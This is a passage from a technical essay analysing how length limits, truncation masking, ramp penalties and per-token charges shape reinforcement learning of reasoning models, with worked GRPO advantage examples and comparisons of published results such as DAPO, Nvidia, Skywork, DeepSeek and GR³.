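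| With masking | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without masking | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Without masking | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The unmasked model scores higher in every column. On the competition papers it leads by 1.2 points at 32,000 tokens and by 0.3 to 0.6 at 64,000. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME24 score at 0.7 points, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance. The largest gap is about three points, on the newer programming test, which is odd because this stage trained only on mathematics.

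### What a short first stage adds

The same paper examines whether the 8,000-token stage is worth having. The stage initially appears unhelpful. Over about 600 steps, the average response fell from more than 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, and accuracy also fell. Accuracy then recovered somewhat, but length did not. After 1,200 steps the model scored 44.6% on AIME25, down from 48.4% before reinforcement learning began.

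The result reversed in the next stage, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens. The model that had been through the short stage climbed to 56.7%, while a model that skipped it improved more slowly and levelled off at 51.8%. Spending longer in the short stage didn't improve the final score. Models that spent 1,600 and 2,300 steps there scored higher at the end of it, but reached 56.7% and 54.8% after the 16,000-token stage.

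Liu, Yang and colleagues conjecture that the short limit forces the model to compress its reasoning. Their starting model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which is about a hundred times its size, and DeepSeek-R1's responses may have been too long and complex for it to reproduce well. This is plausible, but the short stage also used easier questions and added many training steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The other model levelled off, which is some evidence that it didn't merely need more steps.

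The paper doesn't state whether masking was on during this experiment. It probably was, because the stage-by-stage comparison carried the masked model forward from each stage to the next. If so, responses got a fifth shorter without any direct penalty for running over. Mask-after could do that, since with 30% of responses truncated it keeps about 30% of the cutoff's push towards finishing. Mask-before has no such push, although it could still shorten responses a little if shorter ones are more often right. The paper says only that masking drops the whole sample, which could describe either form, but the shortening suggests mask-after.

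A short first stage does not always help. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on programming problems and found that a tight early limit permanently reduced response length and diversity. After a certain amount of training, raising the limit recovered very little. The Skywork and Nvidia models had both already been trained to imitate long reasoning, which a short limit could trim. The models in the coding experiments came from ordinary instruction training, so they may have had less to trim and more to learn about using a long allowance. None of these projects tested that explanation.

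### Masking only some of the truncated responses

A response can hit the limit because it needed more room or because it got stuck repeating itself, and masking exempts both kinds from the penalty. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore mask a truncated response only if it meets three conditions. The checker must not have marked it as incorrect, its last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them, and a random draw must select it. Every other truncated response receives the usual penalty. The group average includes all responses, so this is a partial form of mask-after.

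One experiment compared no masking, full masking and partial masking at several rates. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the length limit, though masking just 30% of the eligible responses led to about the same growth rate as masking all of them. Heavier masking also made responses to the same question more alike.

Accuracy rose quickly to a peak and then fell. With less masking, the peak came later and was higher. Partial masking ended with better accuracy than either extreme. This matches the algebra above, in which mask-after lets responses grow until many of them hit the limit. It also suggests caution about short experiments, because a comparison that stops at the early peak will favour heavy masking.

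### The case against masking

The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that developers should never mask overlong responses, because masking creates a mismatch between training and use. An unfinished response is a failure for the user, but masking leaves it out of the update, so nothing in training discourages the model from producing it.

This claim is right for mask-before, as experiments by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both show, but it is too strong for mask-after. kalomaze recognizes that DAPO computes the average before masking and counts this as a second bias, since truncated responses affect the baseline but are then left out of the update. But the zeros in the baseline also limit growth in response length, so removing them would eliminate that bias but make the runaway growth worse.

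The post's example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The team reported that filtering overlong responses was essential for stability, and later that rewards were going up while test results got worse. They eventually blamed the batch size and said that raising it from 32 questions to 128 had solved the problem. kalomaze thinks the same charts show runs that had merely not collapsed yet, and suspects that the mask was the cause, because harder questions need longer responses and a mask therefore removes the hardest material first. kalomaze admits that there are too many other differences to prove this. The example is weak evidence about masking, but the point about hard questions doesn't depend on it. If most responses to a question overrun, that question will contribute little to the update, however long training goes on.

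*DAPO* is weaker support for overlong filtering than its reputation suggests. According to verl's *Recipe*, the guide to running DAPO in the library it was built on, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter. The guide leaves the filter out because, it says, the filter overlaps with DAPO's other treatment of long responses, a penalty that grows near the limit. The guide's own reproduction reached 52% on AIME24 without the filter. kalomaze objects to the word "overlap", since the penalty pushes the model to be brief and the filter does not, and the objection seems fair. Either way, the filter's six-point gain was measured against plain GRPO, and the best recipe didn't need it.

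Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* makes the opposite case. DeepCoder is a 14-billion-parameter programming model that learned with limits of 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens, and with masking taken from DAPO. Agentica credits the masking for the model's ability to use 64,000 tokens, twice what it ever had in training. These are its scores on LiveCodeBench, next to those of the model it started from:

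| Tokens allowed in the test | DeepCoder | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| 32,000 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| 64,000 | 60.6 | 53.0 |

DeepCoder scores higher when given more tokens, and the starting model doesn't. But there was no version of DeepCoder trained without masking, so the table can't show that masking caused the gain. Reinforcement learning on hard programming problems might have lengthened the responses anyway. In the first row, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scores nearly five points below the model it started from, and Agentica acknowledges that the limit often cuts off DeepCoder's longer responses.

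The Nvidia experiment partly supports DeepCoder's claim. Doubling the allowance from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised the masked model's scores by 2.2 points on both competition exams and the unmasked model's by 1.6 and 1.3, so masking did produce a model that gains somewhat more from extra room, as Agentica says. But the masked model started from a lower score and was still behind at 64,000 tokens, which is why Liu, Yang and colleagues say their results contradict the claim.

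### Why the results disagree

The truncation rate explains part of the disagreement. A rule for truncated responses can't matter much when there are hardly any, which is why the two versions in the Nvidia study converge at 24,000 tokens. But the truncation rate can't explain why masking helped at 8,000 tokens in that study and didn't help in Skywork's, since the limit was the same and the truncation rates were similar, at 30% and 40%.

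One possible reason is the rule that masking was compared against. He and colleagues gave truncated responses a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave them a negative reward. If wrong answers scored 0 in their setup, the penalty was the harsher "minus one if late" rule, which in the group of eight does not push against wrong answers that finish on time. Masking would look better compared with that rule than with a reward of 0 for truncated responses. If wrong answers also scored −1, the two rules were equivalent and this explanation fails.

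The starting models and training questions also differed, and Skywork's result comes from AIME24 alone. *DAPO* differs more, since it started with a base model that still had to learn to reason at length. Penalising long attempts could do more harm to such a model than to one that already writes too much.

The effect of filtering also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a set of experiments on common training tricks, tested filtering on an 8-billion-parameter base model with several length limits and datasets. It found that filtering made responses more accurate and clearer on tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning, but did little for tasks with a long tail of very long responses. This is what we would expect if filtering helps when a few responses happen to exceed the limit, but not when most do.

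The gap between the training limit and the length allowed in use probably matters more than the truncation rate, as it did for F and G. Every Nvidia test allowed at least 32,000 tokens, so a penalty at a training limit of 8,000 fell on many responses that the test would have let finish. At a limit of 32,000, the penalty matched the main test, and masking discarded a correct signal. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend masking in the early stages and penalising in the later ones. Skywork's later stages raised accuracy without any early masking, so early masking may be optional. But no experiment here gives a reason to keep masking once the training limit reaches the length that users will allow.

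## Penalties that grow as a response nears the limit

Under a cutoff, a right answer that ends just before the limit earns as much as one that ends thousands of tokens earlier. A ramp penalty lowers the score over the last stretch before the limit instead. The best-known version comes from *DAPO*, which calls it "soft overlong punishment" and adds this term to the reward for correctness:

- 0, if n ≤ T − B
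- −(n − (T − B))/B, if T − B < n ≤ T
- −1, if n > T

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, T is the length limit and B is the width of a buffer in front of it. DAPO sets an expected maximum of 16,384 tokens and adds a buffer of 4,096, so generation stops at 20,480. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the deduction, which gives these scores:

| Response | Correctness | Deduction | Score |
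|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, 18,432 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 18,432 tokens | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Truncated at 20,480, no answer yet | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Truncated at 20,480, right answer already written | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The deduction is zero for the first 16,384 tokens, which is four fifths of the allowance. DAPO's responses settled at about 5,000 tokens, so a typical response could triple in length without any deduction. The ramp therefore softens the limit rather than penalizing every token. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, uses the same formula and notes that it "does not incentivize shorter completions". That is true up to the threshold, but inside the buffer a shorter response scores higher.

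The limit is also less soft than the name suggests, because the graded penalty doesn't reduce the drop in score at the limit. A correct answer that ends just before token 20,480 scores about 0, while a response cut off there without an answer scores −2. That drop of 2 is the same as under a plain cutoff, where the score falls from 1 to −1.

### Applying the ramp to the group of eight

With a threshold of 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,000, the eight responses have a mean score of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 1.33.

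| Response | Score | Advantage with ramp | Advantage with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C (right, before the buffer) | 1 | +1.32 | +1.29 |
| D (right, 6,500 tokens) | 0.75 | +1.13 | +1.29 |
| B (wrong, 4,500 tokens) | −1 | −0.19 | −0.77 |
| E (wrong, 7,500 tokens) | −1.75 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| F, G, H (truncated) | −2 | −0.94 | −0.77 |

B changes the most. The truncated responses pull the group mean down so far that B, a short wrong answer, is only slightly worse than average, and the push against it shrinks by three quarters. E is just as wrong, but the push against it hardly shrinks. The ramp therefore mostly teaches the model that a wrong answer is less bad if it comes early.

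F and G do worse than before, so the ramp alone increases the penalty that DAPO criticizes in a cutoff, and only masking would remove that penalty.

B's advantage can even turn positive. Relative to a short wrong answer, each right answer raises the group's total score by 2 and each truncated response lowers it by 1. If no responses finish inside the buffer, short wrong answers therefore score above the group average whenever truncated responses outnumber right ones by more than two to one. For example, in a group with one right answer, two short wrong answers and five truncated responses, each short wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38 under a cutoff and +0.38 with the ramp. With the ramp, the update therefore makes short wrong answers more likely.

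The effect of the deduction also depends on the reward scale. If rewards are 0 and 1, a deduction of 1 gives a right answer at the end of the buffer the same score as a short wrong answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which extends the ramp to many budgets, halves the deduction for this reason. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* rescales rewards to −1 and 1, but the library's default target range is 0 to 1. Someone who turns on the ramp without changing that range gets a penalty twice as large as DAPO's, relative to the gap between right and wrong answers.

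### How much earlier it pays to stop

The toy model from the section on cutoffs, with a spread of 1,000 tokens, gives a rough size for the effect. Adding a ramp from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens moves the best aim as follows:

| Question | Best aim, cutoff | Best aim, ramp | Right and on time, cutoff | Right and on time, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (s = 500) | 4,300 | 3,500 | over 99% | over 99% |
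| Medium (s = 3,000) | 6,000 | 5,200 | 85% | 82% |
| Hard (s = 12,000) | 6,400 | 5,200 | 39% | 35% |

The best target length is well below the threshold in every row, because a policy that cannot control its length exactly will sometimes land in the buffer. The ramp therefore affects even responses that it never penalizes. On the easy question, responses are still much longer than necessary, since 2,500 tokens would already give 99% accuracy. The hard question loses the most length and accuracy.

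The ramp also reduces the advantage of finishing a line of reasoning. In the earlier example, a response at token 7,000 can either guess (10% right) or continue (50% likely to finish, and then 90% right). Under the cutoff on the −1/+1 scale, continuing has an expected reward 0.7 higher than guessing. With the ramp, the difference falls to 0.33, assuming that a finished response would end at about 7,500 tokens. Continuing is still better, whereas guessing is better under the rule that gives late responses −1 on the 0/1 scale.

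### When every answer in a group is wrong

Under plain GRPO, a group of responses that are all wrong has no effect on the update. The ramp changes this. Response i now scores −1 − dᵢ, where dᵢ is its deduction for length, and the −1 cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean:

advantageᵢ = (mean(d) − dᵢ) / std(d)

If all eight responses in the example were wrong, their advantages would depend only on length. A, B and C would score −1, D −1.25, E −1.75 and the three truncated responses −2. The advantages would be +1.11 for A, B and C, +0.55 for D, −0.55 for E and −1.11 for F, G and H. Wrong responses that end before the threshold would tie for the highest advantage and be reinforced nearly as strongly as a right answer in the original group, so the model learns to give shorter wrong responses to questions it cannot solve.

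A smaller penalty would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. Deductions a tenth as large would give this group the same advantages. If only one response out of eight went past the threshold, even by a few dozen tokens, it would get −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. Dr. GRPO, which drops the standard deviation, would keep the advantages in proportion to the deductions.

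DAPO partly avoids this problem through dynamic sampling, which drops every question whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full. The paper's reason is that such groups have zero advantages and so waste space in the batch. With a ramp in the reward, these groups can have nonzero advantages, and dropping the all-wrong ones also stops the model from learning to fail quickly from them. However, the group above with one right answer and five truncated responses passes the filter, and its short wrong answers still get a positive advantage.

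Other software may not give the same protection, depending on how it defines a useless group. An example setting in verl filters on accuracy, as DAPO does, but users can filter on a reward measure instead. NVIDIA's software keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero, and the *DAPO* page in the manual of ms-swift, another training library, describes the same test. If the software applies the ramp before this test, a group of wrong answers with different deductions passes, so the order of these steps matters when combining the ramp with a reward-based filter.

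The side effect remains when the ramp is used without such a filter. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a ramp and GRPO's group advantages, and its list of training settings does not include dynamic sampling. In those runs, if every response in a group was wrong and only some passed 4,096 tokens, training would reward the shorter ones. It is unclear how often this happened. Late in one run, the average response was about 2,000 tokens and 3.5% of responses hit the limit, so most groups probably had few or no deductions.

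### What DAPO's ablation can and cannot show

DAPO reports accuracy on AIME24 as it adds its techniques one at a time. Accuracy starts at 36% with overlong filtering and rises to 38% with a higher upper clipping bound, 41% with the ramp, 42% with a loss averaged over all tokens in the batch and 50% with dynamic sampling.

Three points are about one question out of 30. DAPO added the techniques in only one order, and did not test the ramp alone or remove it from the finished recipe, where it may add nothing. When DAPO added the ramp, it had not yet added dynamic sampling, so all-wrong groups were still pushing the model towards short failures. Some of the eight points attributed to dynamic sampling in the table could come from removing that push.

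Most of DAPO's experiments ran without the filter, so it is also unclear whether the 41% run used the ramp together with masking or in place of it. These two rules would treat F, G and H quite differently.

In verl's reproduction of the same recipe, the full version reached 52%, the version without dynamic sampling 50%, and the version that also lacked the token-averaged loss 44%. Dynamic sampling added two points there, compared with eight in the paper, and the token-averaged loss added six, compared with one. (The 44% run also used an older software version and different GPUs.) If a technique's measured effect can differ by five or six points between two sets of runs, a three-point gain is weak evidence that the ramp helps accuracy.

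The 50% run used DAPO without dynamic sampling, so it presumably had the ramp but no protection against rewarding short failures. It still did nearly as well as the full recipe, so rewarding short failures may do little harm when the threshold is three times the length of a typical response. It should matter more when the threshold is low or the questions are too hard for the model.

### Changing the buffer and the size of the deduction

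The ramp is now a standard option in training software. verl, NVIDIA's library, Hugging Face's library and ms-swift all include it, and inclusionAI's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* and AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward module* document it for two more. Most of them let the user set the buffer's width and a penalty factor, which multiplies the deduction. In verl's DAPO recipe the factor is 1 by default, so the deduction reaches 1 at the limit. NVIDIA's example uses the same value but misleadingly labels it a penalty per excess token, although under DAPO's formula each excess token lowers the reward by 1/4,096.

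Many projects keep DAPO's buffer of 4,096 tokens even when their limit is much lower. Chen and colleagues used it with a limit of 8,192, so the penalty starts halfway to the limit instead of four fifths of the way, as in DAPO. They chose the low limit to save computing time, and used the graded penalty to encourage concise responses without cutting them off at 4,096 tokens. They left the graded penalty out for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had a limit of 15,360. The two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the penalty's effect.

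Their training score, which they call "penalized training accuracy", includes the ramp's deduction, so after rescaling it can range from −0.5 to 1. A run's score can fall because its responses got longer, even if it answers just as many questions correctly.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a length penalty with an adjustable slope and sets a floor on the reward, so that length alone cannot remove all the credit for a good answer.

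### Sparing the hard questions

A fixed ramp penalizes long answers equally whether the question is easy or hard. In the toy model, this reduces accuracy most on the hard question. Several research teams have tried to protect such questions by using the share of correct answers in a group of responses as a measure of difficulty.

*GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with one based on the lengths of the responses in the group. If a high share of the responses to a question are right, the threshold is the mean length of the right answers or the midpoint between the shortest and longest of them, whichever is larger. Right answers longer than the threshold receive a deduction that grows to 0.5 at twice the threshold, and wrong answers receive none. If the share is low, there is no deduction, or optionally DAPO's ramp. If it is in between, the threshold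 is based on the lengths of all the responses, and the deduction applies to the right answers if they are the majority and otherwise to the wrong ones.

The group of eight would fall in the middle category if, for example, "easy" meant at least three quarters right and "hard" at most one quarter. The threshold would be 6,313 tokens, the mean length after truncation. E would lose 0.09 and each truncated response 0.13, much less than the 0.75 and 1 they would lose under the fixed ramp. If every response in a group is wrong, the rule deducts nothing unless the user chooses DAPO's ramp for hard questions.

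On easy questions, though, this rule acts less like a limit. DAPO's ramp has no effect once all responses end before its threshold, but a threshold taken from the group falls as the responses get shorter, so the longest correct answer is nearly always penalized, whether it has 600 tokens or 6,000. Tan and colleagues combine the penalty with their main proposal, which weights rewards by how uncertain the model was while writing, so their gains over DAPO don't isolate the penalty's effect.

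The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which applies a similar rule across a whole batch. It ranks the groups by their share of correct answers and penalizes length only in the top fraction, because penalizing every group can make accuracy collapse early in training as responses get shorter.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this idea, because it compares a fixed ramp with a difficulty-scaled one in otherwise identical training. The scaled ramp multiplies the deduction for a right answer by the share of right answers in its group, while wrong and truncated responses receive the full deduction. D's deduction would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, since three of the eight responses are right. A lone right answer among 16 would lose at most 0.06, at the end of the buffer.

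They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. The token limit was 16,000 in training and 32,000 in testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed ramp | Scaled ramp |
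|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 73.3 (16,600) | 71.7 (11,100) | 78.3 (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8 (10,500) | 68.9 (4,500) | 69.8 (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4 (3,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 77.3 (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 61.4 (14,900) | 67.7 (7,000) | 70.8 (7,400) |

The scaled ramp is more accurate on all four tests, and on AIME25 it scores 6.6 points higher while using 2% more tokens. With the fixed ramp, the model ended slightly below its starting accuracy on AIME25 and MMLU-Pro after a full course of reinforcement learning. The AIME25 figures average 20 attempts at each question across two training runs, so sampling luck explains little of the gap, although two runs is a small number.

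Pardinas and colleagues also sort the AIME25 problems by how often the fixed-ramp model solved them. On the hardest ones, the scaled-ramp model wrote longer responses and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. This is what the method should do, but the sorting exaggerates the gain somewhat. Problems land in the hardest group partly because the fixed-ramp model was unlucky on them, so any other model would tend to do better on them.

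On the easier problems, correct answers were shorter with the scaled ramp than with the fixed one, by 6% in one group and 19% in another. The deduction cannot explain this directly, because the scaled ramp never deducts more than the fixed one. The fall in MMLU-Pro responses from 3,500 tokens to under 2,000 is also hard to attribute to either ramp, since few responses of that length would get near a buffer that ends at 16,000. The training algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length, which tends to shorten correct answers and could account for much of the fall. The experiment had no run without a ramp, so it cannot separate the ramp's effect from the algorithm's.

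## Charges on every token

A ramp leaves most of the length limit free of charge. A per-token charge deducts a fixed amount k for every token, so a response of n tokens earns

R − k·n

where R is the reward for correctness. Training runs that use a charge still need a length limit, but the limit can be generous.

### The point where stopping pays

On the 0/1 scale, a model that stops after n tokens expects to earn q(n) − k·n, where q(n) is its chance of a right answer. One more token adds q′(n) to that chance and costs k. The model should therefore keep going while the next token adds more than k to the chance of being right, and stop where

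q′(n) = k

On the −1/+1 scale, with its wider gap between right and wrong, the threshold is k/2.

For the toy curve, the best length is s·ln(1/(k·s)), and accuracy at that length is 1 − k·s. The table uses k = 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, so the penalty for 20,000 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. The last column repeats the toy model of a zero-reward cutoff at 8,000 tokens, with a spread of 1,000.

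| Question | Best length, charge | Accuracy there | Best aim, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 500 | 1,800 | 98% | 4,300 |
| s = 3,000 | 5,700 | 85% | 6,000 |
| s = 6,000 | 7,200 | 70% | 6,300 |
| s = 12,000 | 6,100 | 40% | 6,400 |
| s = 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 6,500 |

The per-token penalty more than halves the length on the easiest question, where a cutoff leaves thousands of wasted tokens. As questions get harder, the best length first grows, peaks at about 7,400 tokens near s = 7,400, and then shrinks. At s = 20,000, even the first token adds only 1/20,000 to the chance of success, which equals the penalty for that token, so the model learns to give up immediately. A cutoff never teaches this, because it doesn't penalize tokens below the limit.

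Under this charge, a model that judges its own length badly also has no reason to aim shorter as a safety margin. Running 500 tokens too long lowers its reward by 0.025, whereas under a cutoff it can lose the whole reward.

### The eight responses under a charge

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all eight responses finish. At the same k, the mean score is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.53.

| Response | Score | Advantage with charge | Advantage without charge |
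|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 3,000) | 0.85 | +1.10 | +0.77 |
| B (wrong, 4,500) | −0.23 | −0.92 | −1.29 |
| C (right, 5,000) | 0.75 | +0.92 | +0.77 |
| D (right, 6,500) | 0.68 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| E (wrong, 7,500) | −0.38 | −1.20 | −1.29 |
| F (right, 9,000) | 0.55 | +0.54 | +0.77 |
| G (right, 10,500) | 0.48 | +0.40 | +0.77 |
| H (wrong, 12,000) | −0.60 | −1.62 | −1.29 |

F and G now become more likely, although an 8,000-token cutoff would have made them less likely. Training reinforces G little more than a third as strongly as A.

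The ramp's problem with short failures is more widespread here, because lengths nearly always differ and so nearly every all-wrong group is ranked by length. If all eight responses were wrong, A would have an advantage of +1.46, almost twice what a right answer gets in the mixed group without a charge. As with the ramp, the size of k makes no difference. The same happens when all eight are right. On questions the model has mastered, even a tiny k pushes at full strength towards shorter answers until some start to go wrong, so under plain GRPO the stopping condition is only a rough guide to where training ends up.

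With a generous limit, training must also wait for H to finish again. DeepSeek handles this with asynchronous generation, so the update does not wait for the slowest responses. Short responses then arrive first and dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek's software can discard some of the short ones.

### How DeepSeek prices reasoning effort

DeepSeek (2026) derives the same stopping condition in its technical report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and uses it to let users choose how long the model thinks. During reinforcement learning, the system prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100. The model answers each question several times at each of a few effort levels. The update compares a response only with others at the same level, because the same correct answer scores lower where the penalty per token is larger.

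A response with ℓ reasoning tokens loses

min( C_max , k(b)·ℓ/L_norm )

where L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest deduction allowed. The coefficient falls exponentially as the requested effort rises:

k(b) = k₀·exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here k₀ is the coefficient at the lowest effort level, b_min, and τ sets how quickly the price falls. As long as the deduction is below the cap, the best length is where p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L_norm, with p(ℓ) the chance of solving the question after ℓ tokens. DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of another token decays exponentially, p′(ℓ) ≈ a·exp(−ℓ/s). (The toy curve fits this exactly, with a = 1/s.) Solving for the length gives

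ℓ* ≈ s·ln(a·L_norm/k₀) + (s/τ)·(b − b_min)

Under the exponential schedule, equal increases in effort therefore add equal numbers of tokens for a given question. Raising b by τ adds s tokens, which is 3,000 for the medium toy question and 12,000 for the hard one. The same increase can also make it worthwhile to reason about a question that was previously abandoned. At s = 20,000, it divides the per-token penalty by e, which raises the best length from zero to 20,000 tokens.

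The cap keeps a long right answer from scoring below a short wrong one, provided C_max is less than the gap between right and wrong. The drawback, which DeepSeek mentions only briefly, is that tokens past the cap add nothing to the charge. Suppose C_max is 0.5 on the 0/1 scale, so that the toy charge stops growing at 10,000 tokens, and the length limit is 32,000. For s = 6,000, stopping at 7,200 tokens earns 0.34, while running to the limit earns almost 0.50. For s = 20,000, running to the limit earns 0.30 and giving up earns nothing. Stopping early is still better only on easier questions, so a low cap with a much higher length limit can encourage the model to use every available token. Whether this happens in DeepSeek's training depends on C_max and k₀, and its derivation doesn't give values for either.

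DeepSeek calls the derivation a local approximation and does not claim that measured lengths must follow a straight line. The effort instruction may change the model's strategy directly, agents differ in how many turns they take, and normalising rewards within each subgroup changes the strength of the update. The formula also stops holding once the cap applies.

The measurements partly agree with the formula. Over eight reasoning benchmarks, going from effort 25 to 100 raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 76.3% and made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. On AIME 2026, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. On MathArena Apex 2025, a much harder set of competition problems, it grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. The harder questions gained far more tokens, as the formula predicts. But length did not grow linearly with effort. Effort 25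 used about 40% of the tokens used at effort 100, and efforts of 60 to 80 still used less than half while reaching most of the top accuracy, so most of the growth came near the top of the scale.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the per-token penalty. There is no comparison run without it, and after reinforcement learning the model learned to imitate more than 40 teacher models in a final training stage.

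For the earlier DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) combined a length penalty with a length limit. V4 has three modes: no reasoning, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, each with its own length penalty and its own context window, which acts as a length limit. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The modes produce outputs of different lengths, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty and how much from the window.

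### Charging only right answers

A length penalty lets the model earn more reward by writing shorter responses, whether or not they are correct. Li, Lou and colleagues show that an additive penalty enters every advantage with the same weight, even in groups where all responses get the same task reward. They trained with several penalty weights, and in every run response length fell quickly and the task reward fell with it.

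The simplest fix is to penalize length only in right answers, so a right answer earns 1 − k·n and a wrong one earns 0 at any length. When every answer in a group is wrong, each again has zero advantage. This also removes the incentive to give up, because an instant wrong answer no longer earns more than a long one. In the toy model, the best length at s = 20,000 rises from zero to about 8,900 tokens, with 36% accuracy. At s = 3,000 it falls only slightly, from 5,700 to 5,300.

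The repair has a price, though. Long failures no longer cost more than short ones, so B and H get the same push.

### Scoring length against the group

A fixed k also ignores how long a question needs. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, therefore scores length relative to the other responses in the group. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, give its length term as

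0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer receives this value, and a wrong answer receives it only if it is negative, so short wrong answers earn no bonus. Among the eight, A gets +0.5, D +0.11, F −0.17 and G −0.33. B and E get 0, and H gets −0.5.

This solves only part of the problem. In a group where every answer is wrong, the shorter half scores 0 and the longer half scores below 0, so the shorter failures still have positive advantages. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried the Kimi reward, training collapsed, which they attribute to applying the length term whether or not the answer was right. Moonshot did train a working model with this reward, so the weight on the length term or the rest of the training recipe must matter too.

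Relative length rewards can also reduce accuracy when they apply only to correct answers. A rule by Arora and Zanette penalizes only correct answers, by an amount that depends on how many standard deviations a response's length is above or below the mean. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with it at four strengths. Accuracy on AIME24 stayed between 25% and 30%, close to the original 28.9%, but accuracy on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, fell from 83.9% to between 74% and 78%. Li, Lou and colleagues found a larger loss on MATH500, with 60.5% accuracy at one strength against 87.2% for plain GRPO, and again no loss on AIME24.

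The likely reason is that the penalty per token rises as the lengths of correct answers converge. If correct answers to an easy question differ by only 200 tokens, trimming 200 tokens raises the reward as much as trimming 2,000 does on a question where they differ by 2,000. The pressure to shorten therefore never fades, and it is strongest on easy questions.

Li, Lou and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

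R / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ̄ is the group's average length and α is a fixed strength, 0.33 in the experiments. A wrong answer still earns 0. The multiplication also works for rewards that are not binary, such as a score from a model that judges chat responses. The table applies both repairs to the eight responses.

| Response | Charge on right answers only | GR³ |
|---|---|---|
| A (right, 3,000) | +1.30 | +1.06 |
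| C (right, 5,000) | +1.00 | +0.88 |
| D (right, 6,500) | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| F (right, 9,000) | +0.41 | +0.60 |
| G (right, 10,500) | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| B, E, H (wrong) | −1.22 | −1.28 |

Under GR³, if the policy settles where neither a longer nor a shorter answer would improve its reward, given the group average, then n·q′(n)/q(n) = α/(1 + α). On the toy curve, the best length is then about 2.35·s for every question, or 1,200 tokens at s = 500 and 7,000 at s = 3,000, with 90% accuracy in both cases. Giving up on a hard question is never optimal under this rule. At s = 20,000 the best length would be 47,000 tokens, so only the length limit keeps the answer shorter.

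The team chooses the largest α for which a correct answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of cases during a short trial. This condition can fail in groups where every response gets the top reward, so the team filters those groups out. The filter also removes the groups where length would be the only signal.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, they got the following accuracies in percent, with average tokens in brackets.

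| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.4 (13,213) | 39.4 (14,032) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| Plain GRPO | 57.1 (11,079) | 44.7 (12,540) | 92.1 (5,006) |
| GR³ | 60.1 (7,923) | 46.9 (8,582) | 94.0 (1,764) |

GR³ did better than plain GRPO with far fewer tokens and without the loss on easy problems. On LiveCodeBench, the same-sized model scored slightly lower than plain GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used about two thirds as many tokens. With α = 1, responses became much shorter but most of the accuracy gain disappeared, so the method still needs tuning.

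### Guards against collapse

Other researchers keep a subtractive penalty but limit when it applies. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts α·L/L_max, where L is the response's length and L_max the maximum, and recommends a small α so that the penalty does not interfere with the main reward. But a small α does not help in groups of responses that differ only in length.

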